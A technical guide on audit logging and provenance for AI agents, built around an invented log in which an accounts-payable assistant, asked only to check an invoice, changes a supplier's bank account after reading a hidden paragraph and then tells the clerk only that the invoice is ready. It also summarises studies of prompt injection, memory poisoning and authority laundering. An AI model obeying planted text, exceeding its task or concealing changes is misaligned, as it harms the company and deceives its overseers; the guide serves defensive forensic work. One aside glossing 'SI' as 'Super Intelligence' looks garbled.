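time: 2026-09-14T09:12:03Z        run: ap-0914-031
started_by: clerk-04, staff login, typed in finance system
agent: ap-assistant               account_used: svc-ap
config: cfg-118
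request: "Check invoice 5530 against the supplier's record
          and tell me whether it is ready for approval."
```

entry: 4            event: tool_result
time: 2026-09-14T09:12:06Z        run: ap-0914-031
tool: read_invoice                answers_entry: 3
source: invoice mailbox, message 88213, attachment 1
sender: outside the company
returned_text: stored copy T-7719
status: ok

entry: 9            event: tool_call
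time: 2026-09-14T09:12:11Z        run: ap-0914-031
tool: update_vendor_bank_details  requested_in_entry: 8
arguments: vendor V-2207, account 00009036
authorization: allowed (svc-ap may change any vendor record)
approval: none required

entry: 10           event: tool_result
time: 2026-09-14T09:12:12Z        run: ap-0914-031
tool: update_vendor_bank_details  answers_entry: 9
status: ok                        finance_system_change: CH-40418
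account_before: 00004471          account_after: 00009036

entry: 12           event: end
time: 2026-09-14T09:12:15Z        run: ap-0914-031
reason: final message             entries: 12
message: "Invoice 5530 matches the supplier's record
          and is ready for approval."
```

Entries 1 and 9 show that the assistant changed bank details when the clerk had asked only for a check. Entry 12 shows that the assistant did not tell the clerk about the change. Entry 10 contains the old account number, which the finance team can restore, and a change number they can look up in the finance system.

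Entry 4 points to a copy of the text that *read invoice* returned, not to a copy of the invoice itself. The hidden paragraph is visible in that text, but an investigator who opened the PDF would not see it. Extracting the text again might not give the same result if the company has since changed its PDF software.

The authorization line in entry 9 shows that the call was within the service account's permissions and that no rule required an approval. It does not show whether anyone phoned the supplier, because the harness cannot detect that. The log also does not prove that the paragraph in the invoice caused the change, because the order of entries alone does not establish cause.

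### Why the configuration belongs in the record

The same document can lead an agent to different actions depending on how the agent is set up. In Anthropic's browser tests, moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 sharply reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, as did adding safeguards. Updating the model or turning on a filter can therefore be enough to change how an agent responds to a malicious invoice.

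Suppose the invented company notices the wrong account number three weeks after the run. By then an administrator has changed the harness so that it holds every change of bank details for approval. An investigator who feeds the invoice to the current assistant sees it stop and wait, and might conclude that a member of staff made the change. The line "config: cfg-118" in the start entry prevents this mistake, provided the company has kept a description of cfg-118:

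```
config: cfg-118     in_force: 2026-08-31 to 2026-09-21
model: vendor-model-2026-07
system_prompt: ap-prompt, version 14
tools: read_invoice v3, look_up_vendor v2,
       update_vendor_bank_details v1
guardrails: input filter v5; approvals: none
change: added update_vendor_bank_details
changed_by: admin-02              approved_by: finance-lead
reason: "Save clerks from retyping new bank details"
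```

The last three lines show who gave the assistant the power to change bank accounts, which records of single runs cannot show. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log of this sort for a system's whole life, from the choice of model through testing and release to every later change. Under this proposal, prompts, tool definitions and safety policies have version numbers. Approvals and waivers of rules go into the same log as the technical events, each with its owner, reason and scope.

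In one hypothetical case, a bank customer follows a chatbot's advice on a mortgage and later learns that the product was unsuitable. The bank has to find out which version of the model was live, which prompt templates it used and who had approved the release. In many organisations, these facts are spread over configuration files, release logs and email threads. With a single log, the bank could filter by the chatbot's deployment number and see, for instance, whether a change was made before or after it was approved. The bank would still have to examine other records and interview staff to learn why this customer received that advice, because the log shows only the order of events.

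Ojewale and colleagues support the proposal with a small open-source library and two imagined cases, which shows that such a log is practical to build. They did not test whether investigators would work faster or reach better conclusions with one. For each use of a model, their library records only fingerprints of the request and response, the time taken and, optionally, a short preview. For an agent, it would supply the history behind "cfg-118", but another system would have to record the twelve entries of the run.

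Tool definitions are easy to overlook, but they belong in the record because the model uses them to decide which tool to call. If someone rewrites the description of *update vendor's bank details* from "use only when a clerk asks" to "use when details have changed", the assistant may behave differently even though its code is the same. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* advises against recording tool definitions by default, since they can be large. A company can avoid most of the bulk by storing each version once and putting only the version number in each run's record.

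A model provider may send a request to a different model from the one the company named, so OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model requested and the model that responded. Recording both shows a substitution if the provider reports it. If the provider alters a model but keeps its name, the company's log will not show the change.

### Three published lists of fields

A company need not invent its own format, though none of the published ones covers all six questions.

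OpenTelemetry's conventions standardize the names of the fields in a trace so that tools from different makers can read each other's data. The conventions for generative AI are unfinished. *Moved*, a notice on OpenTelemetry's site, directs readers to a separate repository for them. Wang dates the move to June 2026 and reports that on 21 August the conventions still had "Development" status and no official release. Field names may therefore change, so a company that uses them should record which version each entry follows.

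Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. The IETF has not adopted the draft. It dates from August 2026 and expires in February 2027, because Internet-Drafts last at most six months.

The comparison includes TechTarget's checklist as an example of what the trade press tells security managers to ask for. The checklist is not a technical format, and no standards body backs it.

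| What to record | OpenTelemetry | Sharif | TechTarget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who made the request | No field among those for generative AI | No field | "User or agent ID" |
| Text of the request | Optional | Fingerprint only, optional | Yes |
| Text the agent read | Optional | Fingerprint of each tool's response | Names the sources used, without their text |
| Tool call | Name and arguments | Name, and a fingerprint of the arguments | Yes, without detail |
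| Authorization decision | No field | Outcome, with optional reasons for refusal | "Policy enforcement" |
| Human approval | No field | Referrals to a human, and overrides | Human intervention |
| Memory write | Operation in the new repository | No event type | Not listed |
| Hand-over to another agent | Call to an agent | Yes | Yes |
| Configuration | Model and agent version; system prompt and tools optional | Agent version required, model optional, fingerprint recommended | Model version, guardrails, and who changed the model |
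| Result | Errors, and why output stopped | Required for every event | Success or failure |

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the project's list of field names, has fields for nearly everything an agent reads and produces, but most stay empty by default. For every call to an agent, the version from before the move requires only the type of operation and the provider's name, plus some details when available. The company has to switch on the recording of messages and system prompts. If it did not, the trace of the invented run would omit the hidden paragraph. Even with recording on, the conventions let software truncate long messages, which would probably remove the paragraph because it is at the foot of the page.

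OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes the list of retrieved documents optional and recommends including at least an identifier and a relevance score for each. Neither field preserves the document's text or shows who wrote it. A company can add its own fields for the text, its author, the user and the authorization decision, but other companies' software will not be able to interpret them.

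Sharif has nearly the opposite strengths. Every entry must contain an outcome, and the possible outcomes include "denied" and "escalated" (passed to a human or a higher-ranking agent). But to protect privacy, the draft forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log. The log stores a *hash* instead, a short fingerprint computed from the text. Anyone who has a copy of the text can recompute the hash and confirm a match, but nobody can read the text from the hash. For the invented run, the log would prove that the assistant called *update vendor's bank details* but would not show which account number it entered.

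The draft lets a company keep the raw text in a separate, restricted store linked to the log. Because this is an option for debugging, a company could comply fully and still be unable to reconstruct the run. The lack of a field for the requester is harder to explain, since a log can identify staff by pseudonym, as the draft does for people who override an agent. The format allows extra fields, so a company that adopts it should add one for the requester to the start entry.

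In an entry written before an action, "success" means that the harness let the action proceed, but in one written afterwards, it means that the action worked. An auditor who counts successes without checking when each entry was written will count some actions twice and include others that failed.

TechTarget's checklist covers approvals and configuration changes in everyday language, and a manager could use it to question a supplier. Two of its definitions fit chatbots better than agents. It describes input as data the user submitted, which would include the clerk's question but not the text of the invoice. It also calls for the ID of the user *or* agent that initiated an action. When an agent acts for a person, the record needs both IDs to show that the clerk made the request and the agent changed the bank account.

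### Three runs that test the record

#### A run that only read and answered

A run that changes nothing leaves nothing to undo, but it can still leak data. Companies often concentrate their logging on changes, and such logs can miss these leaks. In EchoLeak, an image address in Copilot's answer carried the stolen data out, but a log of changes would have been empty because Copilot changed nothing.

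For this kind of run, the important parts of the record are the retrieved documents and the complete answer, including addresses that the user's screen does not display. Hashes of this text are of little help. If a company learns the name of an attacker's server, it can search stored text in minutes to find every answer that contained the name. It cannot do this with hashes, because no part of a whole answer's hash corresponds to the name.

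#### A run whose tool call was refused

Suppose the invented company's harness had refused the change of bank details. No money would be at risk, and the finance system would have no record of the attempt, but the refusal would still be evidence that something in the run pushed the assistant outside its task. David C's advice to watch failed tool calls only works if someone records them. The entry must include the same arguments as a successful call, because the account number in a refused request may turn up in other invoices. It must also include the rule that stopped the call, so that an analyst can tell an attack from a clerk's legitimate request blocked by a wrong permission setting.

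The record should also cover what happens after the refusal, because the hostile text is still in the prompt and the model may call another tool or produce a request for the clerk to make the change by hand. A record that stops at "refused" would miss an attack that succeeded in either way.

OpenTelemetry's fields for generative AI can show that a call ended in an error, but they have none for a decision to refuse it, so a blocked attack could look much like a network fault. Sharif handles refusals better, with a list of standard reasons that includes a permission the agent does not hold. But the timing rule has a gap, because a refusal recorded as a "tool call" may be logged at any time, even though one recorded as a "decision" must be logged before the action would have run. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, any action that changes something outside the agent must be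 logged before it runs. A company can adopt that stricter rule for every agent that can change records.

If the model reads the hidden paragraph but doesn't act on it, it makes no malicious tool call to refuse. The run's actions look normal, and only the stored text of the invoice shows the attempted attack.

#### An agent that clicks on screens

Some agents operate a computer as a person does. The harness sends the model a picture of the screen, and the model replies with a position to click or text to type. If the accounts-payable assistant worked this way, the entry for the most important moment of the run might read as follows:

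```
entry: 47           event: tool_call
tool: click         arguments: x 812, y 440
authorization: allowed (mouse and keyboard permitted)
```

The entry is accurate and has every field that a named tool call would have, but it doesn't show what the agent did. The click might have saved a new bank account or closed a window, depending on what was on the screen at that position. The record therefore needs the screenshot the model received before the click and another taken afterwards. Where the software can supply them, the page's address and the button's label make the log searchable. The screenshots are too large to fit comfortably inside log entries. Sharif, for example, recommends a maximum of 64 kilobytes per entry and has validators reject anything over 256 kilobytes, so the harness would have to store the screenshots separately and refer to them in the log.

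The authorization decision also means little here, because the harness approves or blocks clicks rather than a tool named *update vendor's bank details*. The finance system is the first software that handles the action as a change to a bank account, so its log has to record the supplier, the old and new account numbers, and the time. To connect that log to the run, the company can give the agent a separate login and record the session number in both the finance log and the run's record. If the agent works in a browser where the clerk has already signed in, the finance system will record the change as the clerk's.

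## Tracing an action back to the input that caused it

The log of the invented accounts-payable run shows that the assistant read a supplier's invoice and then changed that supplier's bank account. To connect the two, an investigator needs the *provenance* of the change, meaning a record of where each piece of content came from and how it reached the decision. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes provenance as one chain from sources, through a tool's arguments and output, to whatever later used that output. It emphasizes the arguments because a legitimate tool can become unsafe when its arguments come from an untrusted source.

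### Presence, match and cause

Someone who blames an invoice for a changed bank account may be making any of three claims:

- *Presence*: the text was in the model's context when it chose the action.
- *Match*: the action agrees with the text, for instance by using an account number that the text supplied.
- *Cause*: without the text, the model would not have taken the action.

A log can establish that a text was present in the model's input if the harness recorded everything it put in the prompt, with one known exception. An inference server keeps intermediate results from text it has already processed (the *KV cache*) to avoid processing it again. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on seven families of open-weight models in which the server kept this data after the harness had abandoned a line of work. The leftover data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, although the abandoned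 text was no longer in the request. Someone reading a log of requests would wrongly conclude that the text could not have reached the model. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly on servers that keep a session open after the harness abandons part of it.

The presence of a hostile instruction in an agent's input is weak evidence that it caused a particular action. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted one hostile instruction in something an agent read, let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks, and checked separately whether its memory system stored the instruction, whether a later task retrieved it, and whether the agent then obeyed. With four of the five memory systems they tested, the agent obeyed in just under a quarter of the tasks that retrieved the instruction, and with the fifth it obeyed in 14%. A search for every run that contained a hostile text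 will therefore return many runs that the text did not affect.

A program can compare a tool call's arguments with the stored text. If a rare string, such as an account number, appears in only one source, that is strong evidence that the value came from there. But *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which proposes a tool for auditing finished runs, points out that agents routinely paraphrase, summarise or translate what they read, so a search for identical wording can miss the connection. Text can also influence which tool the agent picks without supplying any of the arguments. If a false report of an intrusion leads an agent to shut down a server, the only argument may be the server's name, which came from the company's own inventory.

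Saying that an input caused an action implies that the agent would have acted differently without that input. A log of the actual run cannot establish this, so someone has to run the agent again with the suspect text changed or removed. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a comparison can change the explanation. The researchers asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing while the full conversation was in the prompt. After the harness compacted the conversation into a summary, the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100.

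The summary had lost the user's instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions, but the agent deleted nothing in the other 47. The loss alone therefore doesn't explain the deletions. The researchers then reused the same summaries and mailboxes but repeated the instruction in the user's next message. Deletions fell to 13 sessions, so restoring the instruction prevented a little over half of them. Something else contributed to the rest, perhaps the summary's wording, since at least one summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

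### Labelling text on arrival

To make provenance traceable, the harness gives each piece of text an identifier when it arrives and records its source, a trust label and a hash of its content. Shah and Kathrotia call such a piece a *segment* and give it separate labels for its source's authority and its confidentiality. The harness has to derive the trust label from facts it can observe, such as which tool returned the text and which mailbox it came from. It cannot rely on the text itself, because an attacker can type "verified by finance" into an invoice. The trust label doesn't measure accuracy, so an honest supplier's invoice is still untrusted even if every figure in it is correct.

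Each later record lists the segments that went into a step and those that came out. A summary or saved memory gets its own identifier, and its record lists the segments it replaced. When one agent hands work to another, it passes on the identifiers and labels with the task. An investigator can then start from an action and trace it back through the records.

For the invented run, the lineage would look like this:

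```
segment  arrived   source                            trust      hash
s0       start     ap-prompt, version 14             company    b20f...
s1       entry 1   request from clerk-04             staff      91ac...
s2       entry 4   invoice mailbox, message 88213,   untrusted  e47d...
                   sender outside the company
s3       entry 7   finance system, vendor V-2207     company    05b8...
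```

entry 8  model call    read: s0, s1, s2, s3    wrote: s4
entry 9  update_vendor_bank_details            from: s4
         vendor   V-2207      text also in: s3
         account  00009036    text also in: s2 only
```

The line for entry 8 shows that the invoice was in the prompt when the model generated the request for the change. The last line shows that the new account number appears in the invoice and nowhere else, so it almost certainly came from there.

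The lineage does not show why the model decided to change the account. Suppose version 14 of the system prompt told the assistant to update a supplier's record whenever an invoice showed a new account. The assistant might then have made the same change after reading an honest, visible notice, and the company's own instruction would be part of the cause.

A replay can separate these explanations. The investigator restores configuration cfg-118, replaces the finance system with a dummy so that no real account changes, and runs the clerk's request on three versions of the invoice:

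1. the original, with the hidden paragraph
2. a copy without the paragraph
3. a copy that mentions the new account number but contains no command

If the assistant changes the account only with the original, the command is the likely cause. If it also changes the account with the third version, removing hidden commands from invoices will not solve the problem. Each version needs many runs, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. Comparing how often the account changes with each version shows what the paragraph tends to do in this setup, which is strong evidence about the original run but not proof.

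A replay can also mislead when two inputs could each have caused the action alone. If two invoices in the same run carried the same hidden command, removing only one would not prevent the action, so an investigator who tested them separately would clear both. A replay is also only possible while the provider still offers the same model.

A program can build the lineage as a graph and test it automatically. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) makes the user's request and every tool call a node, and draws an arrow to each argument of a call from the source of its value. If it cannot find the source, it treats the value as hostile. It also counts the consecutive untrusted retrievals behind each argument, and takes two or more as a sign that an injection has passed through intermediate steps. The invented account number went straight from the invoice to the tool call, so its count is one, and a direct attack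 like this would not trigger that warning.

### Summaries that drop a constraint

A path through the lineage is most likely to fail at the steps where a model rewrites text. Wang and colleagues followed up their inbox experiment with a larger test of compaction. They inserted a user's constraint, such as a request to see drafts before the agent sends them, into conversations of about 100,000 tokens. They had various programs compact the conversations and used a language model to judge whether each summary still contained the constraint. On average, 17% of the constraints remained.

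Results varied widely around the average. Two methods that shorten text without asking a language model for a summary kept essentially none of the constraints. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on longer conversations, kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the type of conversation. Some of the test conversations were artificial: the researchers joined over a hundred separate chats into one, which makes a single instruction easy to lose. But no method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 constraints that occurred naturally in software tasks.

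When compaction drops a constraint, the resulting action is hard to trace because the prompt contains no hostile text and the constraint is no longer there. The log has to show which constraints were in force before compaction and which remained afterwards. Wang and colleagues' remedy would supply a list of constraints by having a small model read each user message as it arrives and copy any constraint to a separate register. The harness then attaches the register to the summary. The register retained over 90% of the constraints in all three kinds of conversation they tested.

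Summaries can also keep a claim while losing a warning attached to it. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) tested this with a claim that someone had authorised an action. The claim was marked as unverified and as reported only by the person making the request. Five ordinary summarisers dropped the meaning of that marking in 10–13% of cases, and five models that compressed text for memory dropped it in 36–90%, even though nobody was attacking the system. These were fairly small open models, so the rates may not apply to larger ones.

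### Memories that lose their source

Agents with lasting memory periodically turn their history into short reusable statements, a step called *consolidation*. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *authority collapse* for consolidation that keeps a claim but erases the limits its source placed on its use. For example, "The user lives in Seattle" may come from the user or from a third party's report. Only the user's own statement should allow an agent to change the user's profile, but either source can produce the same memory.

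The researchers wrote 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, which came from the user in one and from a source without authority in the other. They tested seven methods of writing memories, most of them adapted from existing products, with seven language models. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations of method and model. The other one avoided it only by storing none of the unauthorised claims.

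That count shows that the problem is widespread, but it includes any combination in which collapse occurred even once. On average across all 49 combinations, the systems stored an unauthorised claim with too much authority in 17.8% of cases, stored it with its limits intact in 8.2%, and did not store it in 74.0%. So when a system stored such a claim, it lost the limits about two-thirds of the time.

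Zhan and colleagues then gave agents memories without any source information. The agents took the action in 50.3% of the cases where it was unauthorised and 49.4% of the cases where it was authorised, so they could not tell the two apart. Without any memory, they never took the action, which confirms that the value they acted on came from the memory. Naming the source in the memory's text lowered the rate of forbidden actions only to 40.5%. Attaching a separate authority label lowered it to 5.8%, and doing both lowered it to 2.7%.

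In a test of a complete system, a model labelled the memories as they were written. Forbidden actions fell from 59 in 350 cases without labels to none with them, while the number of legitimate tasks completed went from 139 to 140. The simple labelling policy treated whatever the user said as authorised and whatever a tool returned as unendorsed. In the invented company, the supplier's invoice and the finance system's record both arrive through tools, so the harness would need finer distinctions.

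An agent's memory can misrecord permissions in the same way. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, tested agents that had to remember changing permissions in procurement, cybersecurity and finance tasks. Even without an attack, the memories wrongly recorded as many as 45.4% of unauthorised requests as authorised. When a memory contained false authorisation, agents acted on it in 99.0% of trials. Safeguards on the memory reduced these errors but could also block legitimate actions.

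### Text that returns in a later session

When an attack works through an agent's memory, the hostile text and the action it causes can be days apart and in different runs. *Poison Once, Exploit Forever* (Zou, Dong et al., 2026) tested web agents that save complete records of past tasks and reuse them. The agent sees hostile text on one website while doing an ordinary task, which it completes normally. Later, during a related task on another site, the harness loads the record of the first task, and the agent follows the hostile text stored in it. A rule that confines the agent to the current site does not stop this attack, because by then the agent has permission to act on the second site.

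Across several versions of the attack, the highest success rates were 32.5% with GPT-5-mini, 23.4% with GPT-5.2 and 19.5% with GPT-OSS-120B. Agents were much more vulnerable when the researchers made websites malfunction. On sites that worked normally, a basic version of the attack succeeded against GPT-5-mini in 4.6% of cases.

For the main results, the researchers put the hostile text directly into the stored records, rather than waiting for the agent to come across it, and chose which record to load. In a check where agents browsed freely, they reached the hostile page in roughly 60–80% of runs, and the success rates in those runs were broadly similar. The study therefore shows that agents act on stored text, but it does not measure how often a real memory system would retrieve it at the right moment.

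An investigator who has only the second run's log will find a permitted action on a permitted site. The memory's write entry points to the earlier run, whose record identifies the hostile page. Shah and Kathrotia add that the company must keep the relevant part of that record for as long as the memory exists, or the entry will point to something that has been deleted.

An investigator may also have to trace more than one memory. In Yang and colleagues' tests, agents that retrieved a hostile instruction sometimes wrote it into new memories. Depending on the system, 18–40% of the tasks that retrieved the instruction received at least one of these later copies. Deleting the original memory would leave the copies in place, so the record of each copy has to list the segments it came from.

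The attack was less effective when the agents' memories already held about 50 ordinary conversations. Agents then carried out the hostile instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and with one memory system they never did.

### Recording every transfer

Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a record whenever it moves content from one place to another. They identify eight such transfers:

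| Transfer | What can go wrong | What the harness records |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: a tool result enters the prompt | The result contains hostile text | Source, labels and hash of each segment, and the tool call that produced it |
| Context assembly: rules, tool definitions and memories enter the prompt | A rule has no control behind it, or an unsuitable memory gets in | Hashes of all three, the control behind each rule, and why each memory was admitted |
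| Compaction: a summary replaces older history | A constraint disappears | Constraints and identifiers kept or lost, and a link to the full history |
| Memory write: content enters lasting memory | The content is unverified | Source segments, labels, writer and any verification |
| Consolidation: the system merges or rewrites memories | A claim loses its source, or an outdated claim survives | Source segments, authority label and the entries replaced |
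| Action: a tool call changes something | The change is unauthorised | Arguments, the segments behind them, and the permission or approval |
| Rollback: the harness restores an earlier state | Part of the abandoned state remains | Identifiers of the restored state and of the server's cache, and effects already made |
| Delegation: another agent receives a task | Errors or excessive permissions spread | Task, source segments, labels, permissions passed on and the result |

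They built software that records all eight and tested it on 240 multi-step runs. Half were benign and included approved sensitive actions, compactions and clean rollbacks. Each of the other 120 contained a planted fault from one of six families, with 20 runs per family:

- an injection that carried a false statement of its source
- a constraint lost in compaction
- authority collapse in memory
- repeated use of a single approval after a rollback
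- a rollback that left data in the server's cache
- a second agent that exceeded its permissions or received untrusted content

The researchers compared their records with standard OpenTelemetry traces of an agent's lifecycle and with a log containing only tool calls. They measured how many faulty runs each record revealed and how often it showed the exact step where the fault began.

| Record | Faulty runs detected | Benign runs wrongly flagged | Faulty step identified |
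|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry lifecycle traces | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checked by ordinary code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with model-based checks added | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The standard traces raised many false alarms because they had no lasting record of approvals, so approved actions looked unauthorised. Ordinary code missed ten faulty runs. In all ten, a constraint disappeared but no recognisable identifier disappeared with it. Adding a model that compares meanings detected eight of the ten.

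Shah and Kathrotia also removed groups of fields from the full records. The share of faulty steps identified fell from 98.3% to 48.3% without the links between segments, to 65.0% without the fields that tie actions to approvals and restored states to the server's cache, and to 83.3% without the before-and-after comparison of rewritten text.

These results look less impressive when counted in runs. Removing the segment links reduced correct answers by 60, the equivalent of three fault families. Removing the approval and cache fields reduced them by 40, or two families. Removing the comparison of rewritten text reduced them by 18, or one family minus the two runs that even the full records had missed. This is probably because each group of fields exposes particular families, and the researchers had chosen families that their fields were designed to expose. For example, a record without cache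 identifiers was bound to miss a fault in the cache.

The test confirms that the software works as intended, but it cannot show that the full records would find 98% of faults in practice, where failures may differ in kind or have several causes. The same researchers produced the benign runs, so the absence of false alarms is also weak evidence about ordinary use. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that the system still needs testing on live workloads. In a more informative trial, other people would choose the faults without seeing the list of fields, and the comparison traces would include the optional message content that OpenTelemetry supports.

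Regardless of the percentages, no analysis of a tool-call log can recover the constraints that a summary dropped or the source that a memory lost, because the log doesn't contain them.

The basic records add little time and storage. Over 20,000 operations, seven of the eight transfers took a median of 12.5–22.1 microseconds to record and check. Compaction took 81.6 microseconds because the software had to compare identifiers before and after. The average record was 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers would produce about half a megabyte.

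Those figures cover only checks by ordinary code and leave out the parts that use the most compute and storage. The model-based checks that provide the last few percentage points each need another call to a model. The full texts that the records point to also take up space in a separate store. For an agent that works through screenshots, Shah and Kathrotia estimate hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes per thousand transfers.

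A company can build its audit trail in stages. Shah and Kathrotia suggest starting with actions and approvals, then adding source labels and links, then rewrites, and finally rollbacks. The first two stages would cover most of what the invented assistant does, because it has no lasting memory and seldom runs long enough to need compaction.

### When everything is untrusted

Labels can also fail by spreading too far, which is called *over-tainting*. Security engineers call data *tainted* if it derives from an untrusted source. When a harness compacts twenty trusted messages and one web page into a summary, the cautious rule is to give the summary the lowest trust label of anything that went into it. The web page then makes the whole summary untrusted, along with everything the agent later derives from it.

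Every run of the invented assistant begins with an invoice, so the cautious rule would mark every later action as untrusted. An investigator searching for actions with untrusted origins would get every action the assistant had ever taken.

Zhan and colleagues tested the use of such labels to control actions. They gave each memory the lowest authority of any source in its history. The labels made the agents safer only by blocking almost all actions. The rate of forbidden actions fell to 5.1%, and the rate of legitimate ones fell from around half to the same level.

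Shah and Kathrotia list four ways to keep labels narrower:

- *Separate summaries.* The harness summarises trusted and untrusted messages separately. This works until the agent has to combine them, as it must to compare an invoice with a supplier's record.
- *A label for each claim.* Each statement in a summary keeps its own source. Some program has to match statements to sources, and if that program is a language model, hostile text can mislead it too. In Zhan and colleagues' complete system, the labelling model agreed with the reference labels for 98.7% of 4,453 memories and gave too much authority to 0.6%, or about 27 memories.
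- *Placeholders.* The harness replaces an old tool result with a short marker and fetches the original if the agent needs it again. Because nothing rewrites the text, its label stays accurate. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of coding agents in which this solved as many tasks as summarising did, at a lower cost. A screenshot of a changing page has to be saved at the time, since nobody can fetch it again later.
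- *Variables.* The model sees only a name for the untrusted content, and ordinary code passes the content from one tool to another. This gives strong protection when the model does not need to read the text, but an invoice assistant usually does.

Recording what may have influenced an action is easier than deciding whether to allow or block it, because an audit trail does not have to reduce everything to one label. For the change of bank details, the trail can list all four segments in the prompt and separately record that the account number appears only in the invoice. The full list keeps an investigator from overlooking a possible influence, and the account number match shows where to look first. Such matches identify the few runs in which someone should have phoned the supplier, though a match alone does not show that an attack occurred.

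## Whose authority the agent used, and how permissions are reviewed

The new account number in the invented run came from the invoice. An investigator who knows this must still find out whether the assistant was authorized to enter it, and on whose behalf. The log's only relevant entry is "allowed (svc-ap may change any vendor record)". This entry gives one account's permissions but doesn't mention the clerk, the clerk's request or the fact that nobody made the phone call.

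### Identity, credential, principal and approver

Many logs have a single "user" field for what are really four separate facts:

| Fact | Meaning | In the invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which agent acted | ap-assistant |
| Credential | The key or token it presented to the other system | The key to the svc-ap account |
| Principal | The person or organisation it acted for | clerk-04, who works for the company |
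| Approver | The person who agreed to this particular step | Nobody |

A credential proves only that whoever used it had it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on identity for AI agents, makes this point about API keys, which are long-lived passwords for software. If a second agent had a copy of the svc-ap key, the finance system would record both agents' changes in the same way.

The principal and the approver can be the same person. If clerk-04 starts a run and also approves its steps, a rule that requires a second person has failed, and a reviewer can see this only if the log has a separate field for each role. When a scheduler starts a run overnight, the principal is the company rather than a clerk, so the company has to name someone responsible for the run. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) calls for every agent to have a unique identity, a named owner,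 an approval record and a list of its credentials.

### Three ways to give an agent access

The way the agent signs in to another system affects how much that system's log can prove. The table shows what the finance system would record for the change of bank details under three common set-ups.

| Set-up | Entry in the finance log | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | svc-ap changed V-2207 | Someone with the svc-ap key made the change | Which clerk the agent was working for, and which agent it was if several use the account |
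| The user's own token | clerk-04 changed V-2207 | Someone used the clerk's access | Whether the clerk or the agent made the change |
| Separate agent identity with delegated authority | ap-assistant changed V-2207 for clerk-04 | The agent made the change with authority from the clerk | Whether the clerk asked for it |

At the invented company, every clerk's runs go through a shared service account, svc-ap. The harness's log names the clerk, and an investigator can match it to the finance system's log by the finance system's change number. But no second system confirms which clerk was involved. A shared account can also give people access that they lack themselves. For example, a trainee who is not allowed to edit suppliers' records could ask the assistant to do it.

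Using the clerk's own token closes that gap, because the agent can do only what the clerk can. But the log then attributes the agent's actions to the clerk. NIST warns that this undermines *non-repudiation*, the ability to prove that a particular person took an action. The token also gives the agent access to everything the clerk can reach, though checking an invoice requires very little of it.

### Tokens that name both user and agent

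Delegated authority usually relies on OAuth, the standard that lets one piece of software use another on a person's behalf. An authorization server issues a signed token, and the software presents it with each call. In OAuth *token exchange*, a published extension (RFC 8693), the agent trades the user's token for a new one that can name them both. For the invented run it might contain:

```
sub:   clerk-04                    the user
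act:   ap-assistant                the agent acting for the user
aud:   finance-system              the system that should accept it
scope: invoice.read vendor.read    what the agent may do
exp:   2026-09-14T09:22:00Z        when it expires
```

The finance system can copy the first two fields into its log. It would also have refused to change the bank details, because the token's scope covers only reading. The clerk may be allowed to edit suppliers' records, but the token passes on only the authority needed to check an invoice.

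Companies do not all use these fields in the same way. McGuinness argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026) that "sub" might mean the user, a program working alone or an AI agent in most current deployments. His draft proposes consistent rules for the fields but would still leave each company to decide which agents may act for which users. If one agent passes work to another, the token can list both. However, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard treats earlier actors as information only and defines no way to validate the path.

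In late 2026 the proposals for agents were still Internet-Drafts, and several had reached their expiry dates:

- Dissanayaka and Senarath (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, proposed naming the agent when the user gives consent. The draft expired in February 2026.
- A draft by Raut would carry the agent's identity through a chain of internal services. The sixth revision had an expiry date of 13 October.
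- The drafts by McGuinness and by Prasad and colleagues had expiry dates of 1 and 2 November.
- The *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026), from July, combines several extensions and adds evidence of the user's consent.

A company can use token exchange today, but it should expect to agree on the details with each supplier.

NIST's work is at an earlier stage. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a concept paper in February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which asked basic questions such as what information an agent's identity must include and whether it should last beyond one task. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing. By mid-November the centre had released a summary of the comments, but NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent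 Identity and Authorization* still listed a draft project description as a future step. ("SI" is short for "Super Intelligence", the page's current term for AI.)

### What one vendor's logs show

Some vendors already sell separate identities for agents. Microsoft's version, Entra Agent ID, was generally available by 2 May 2026, according to *Service Dependencies* (2026), a page in an independent tracker of Microsoft's documentation. A company creates agent identities from a template called a *blueprint*. Microsoft adds a field to its audit logs that distinguishes agents from people and ordinary programs. Companies have to update their monitoring to use this field, because Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing alert rules do not recognise the new values.

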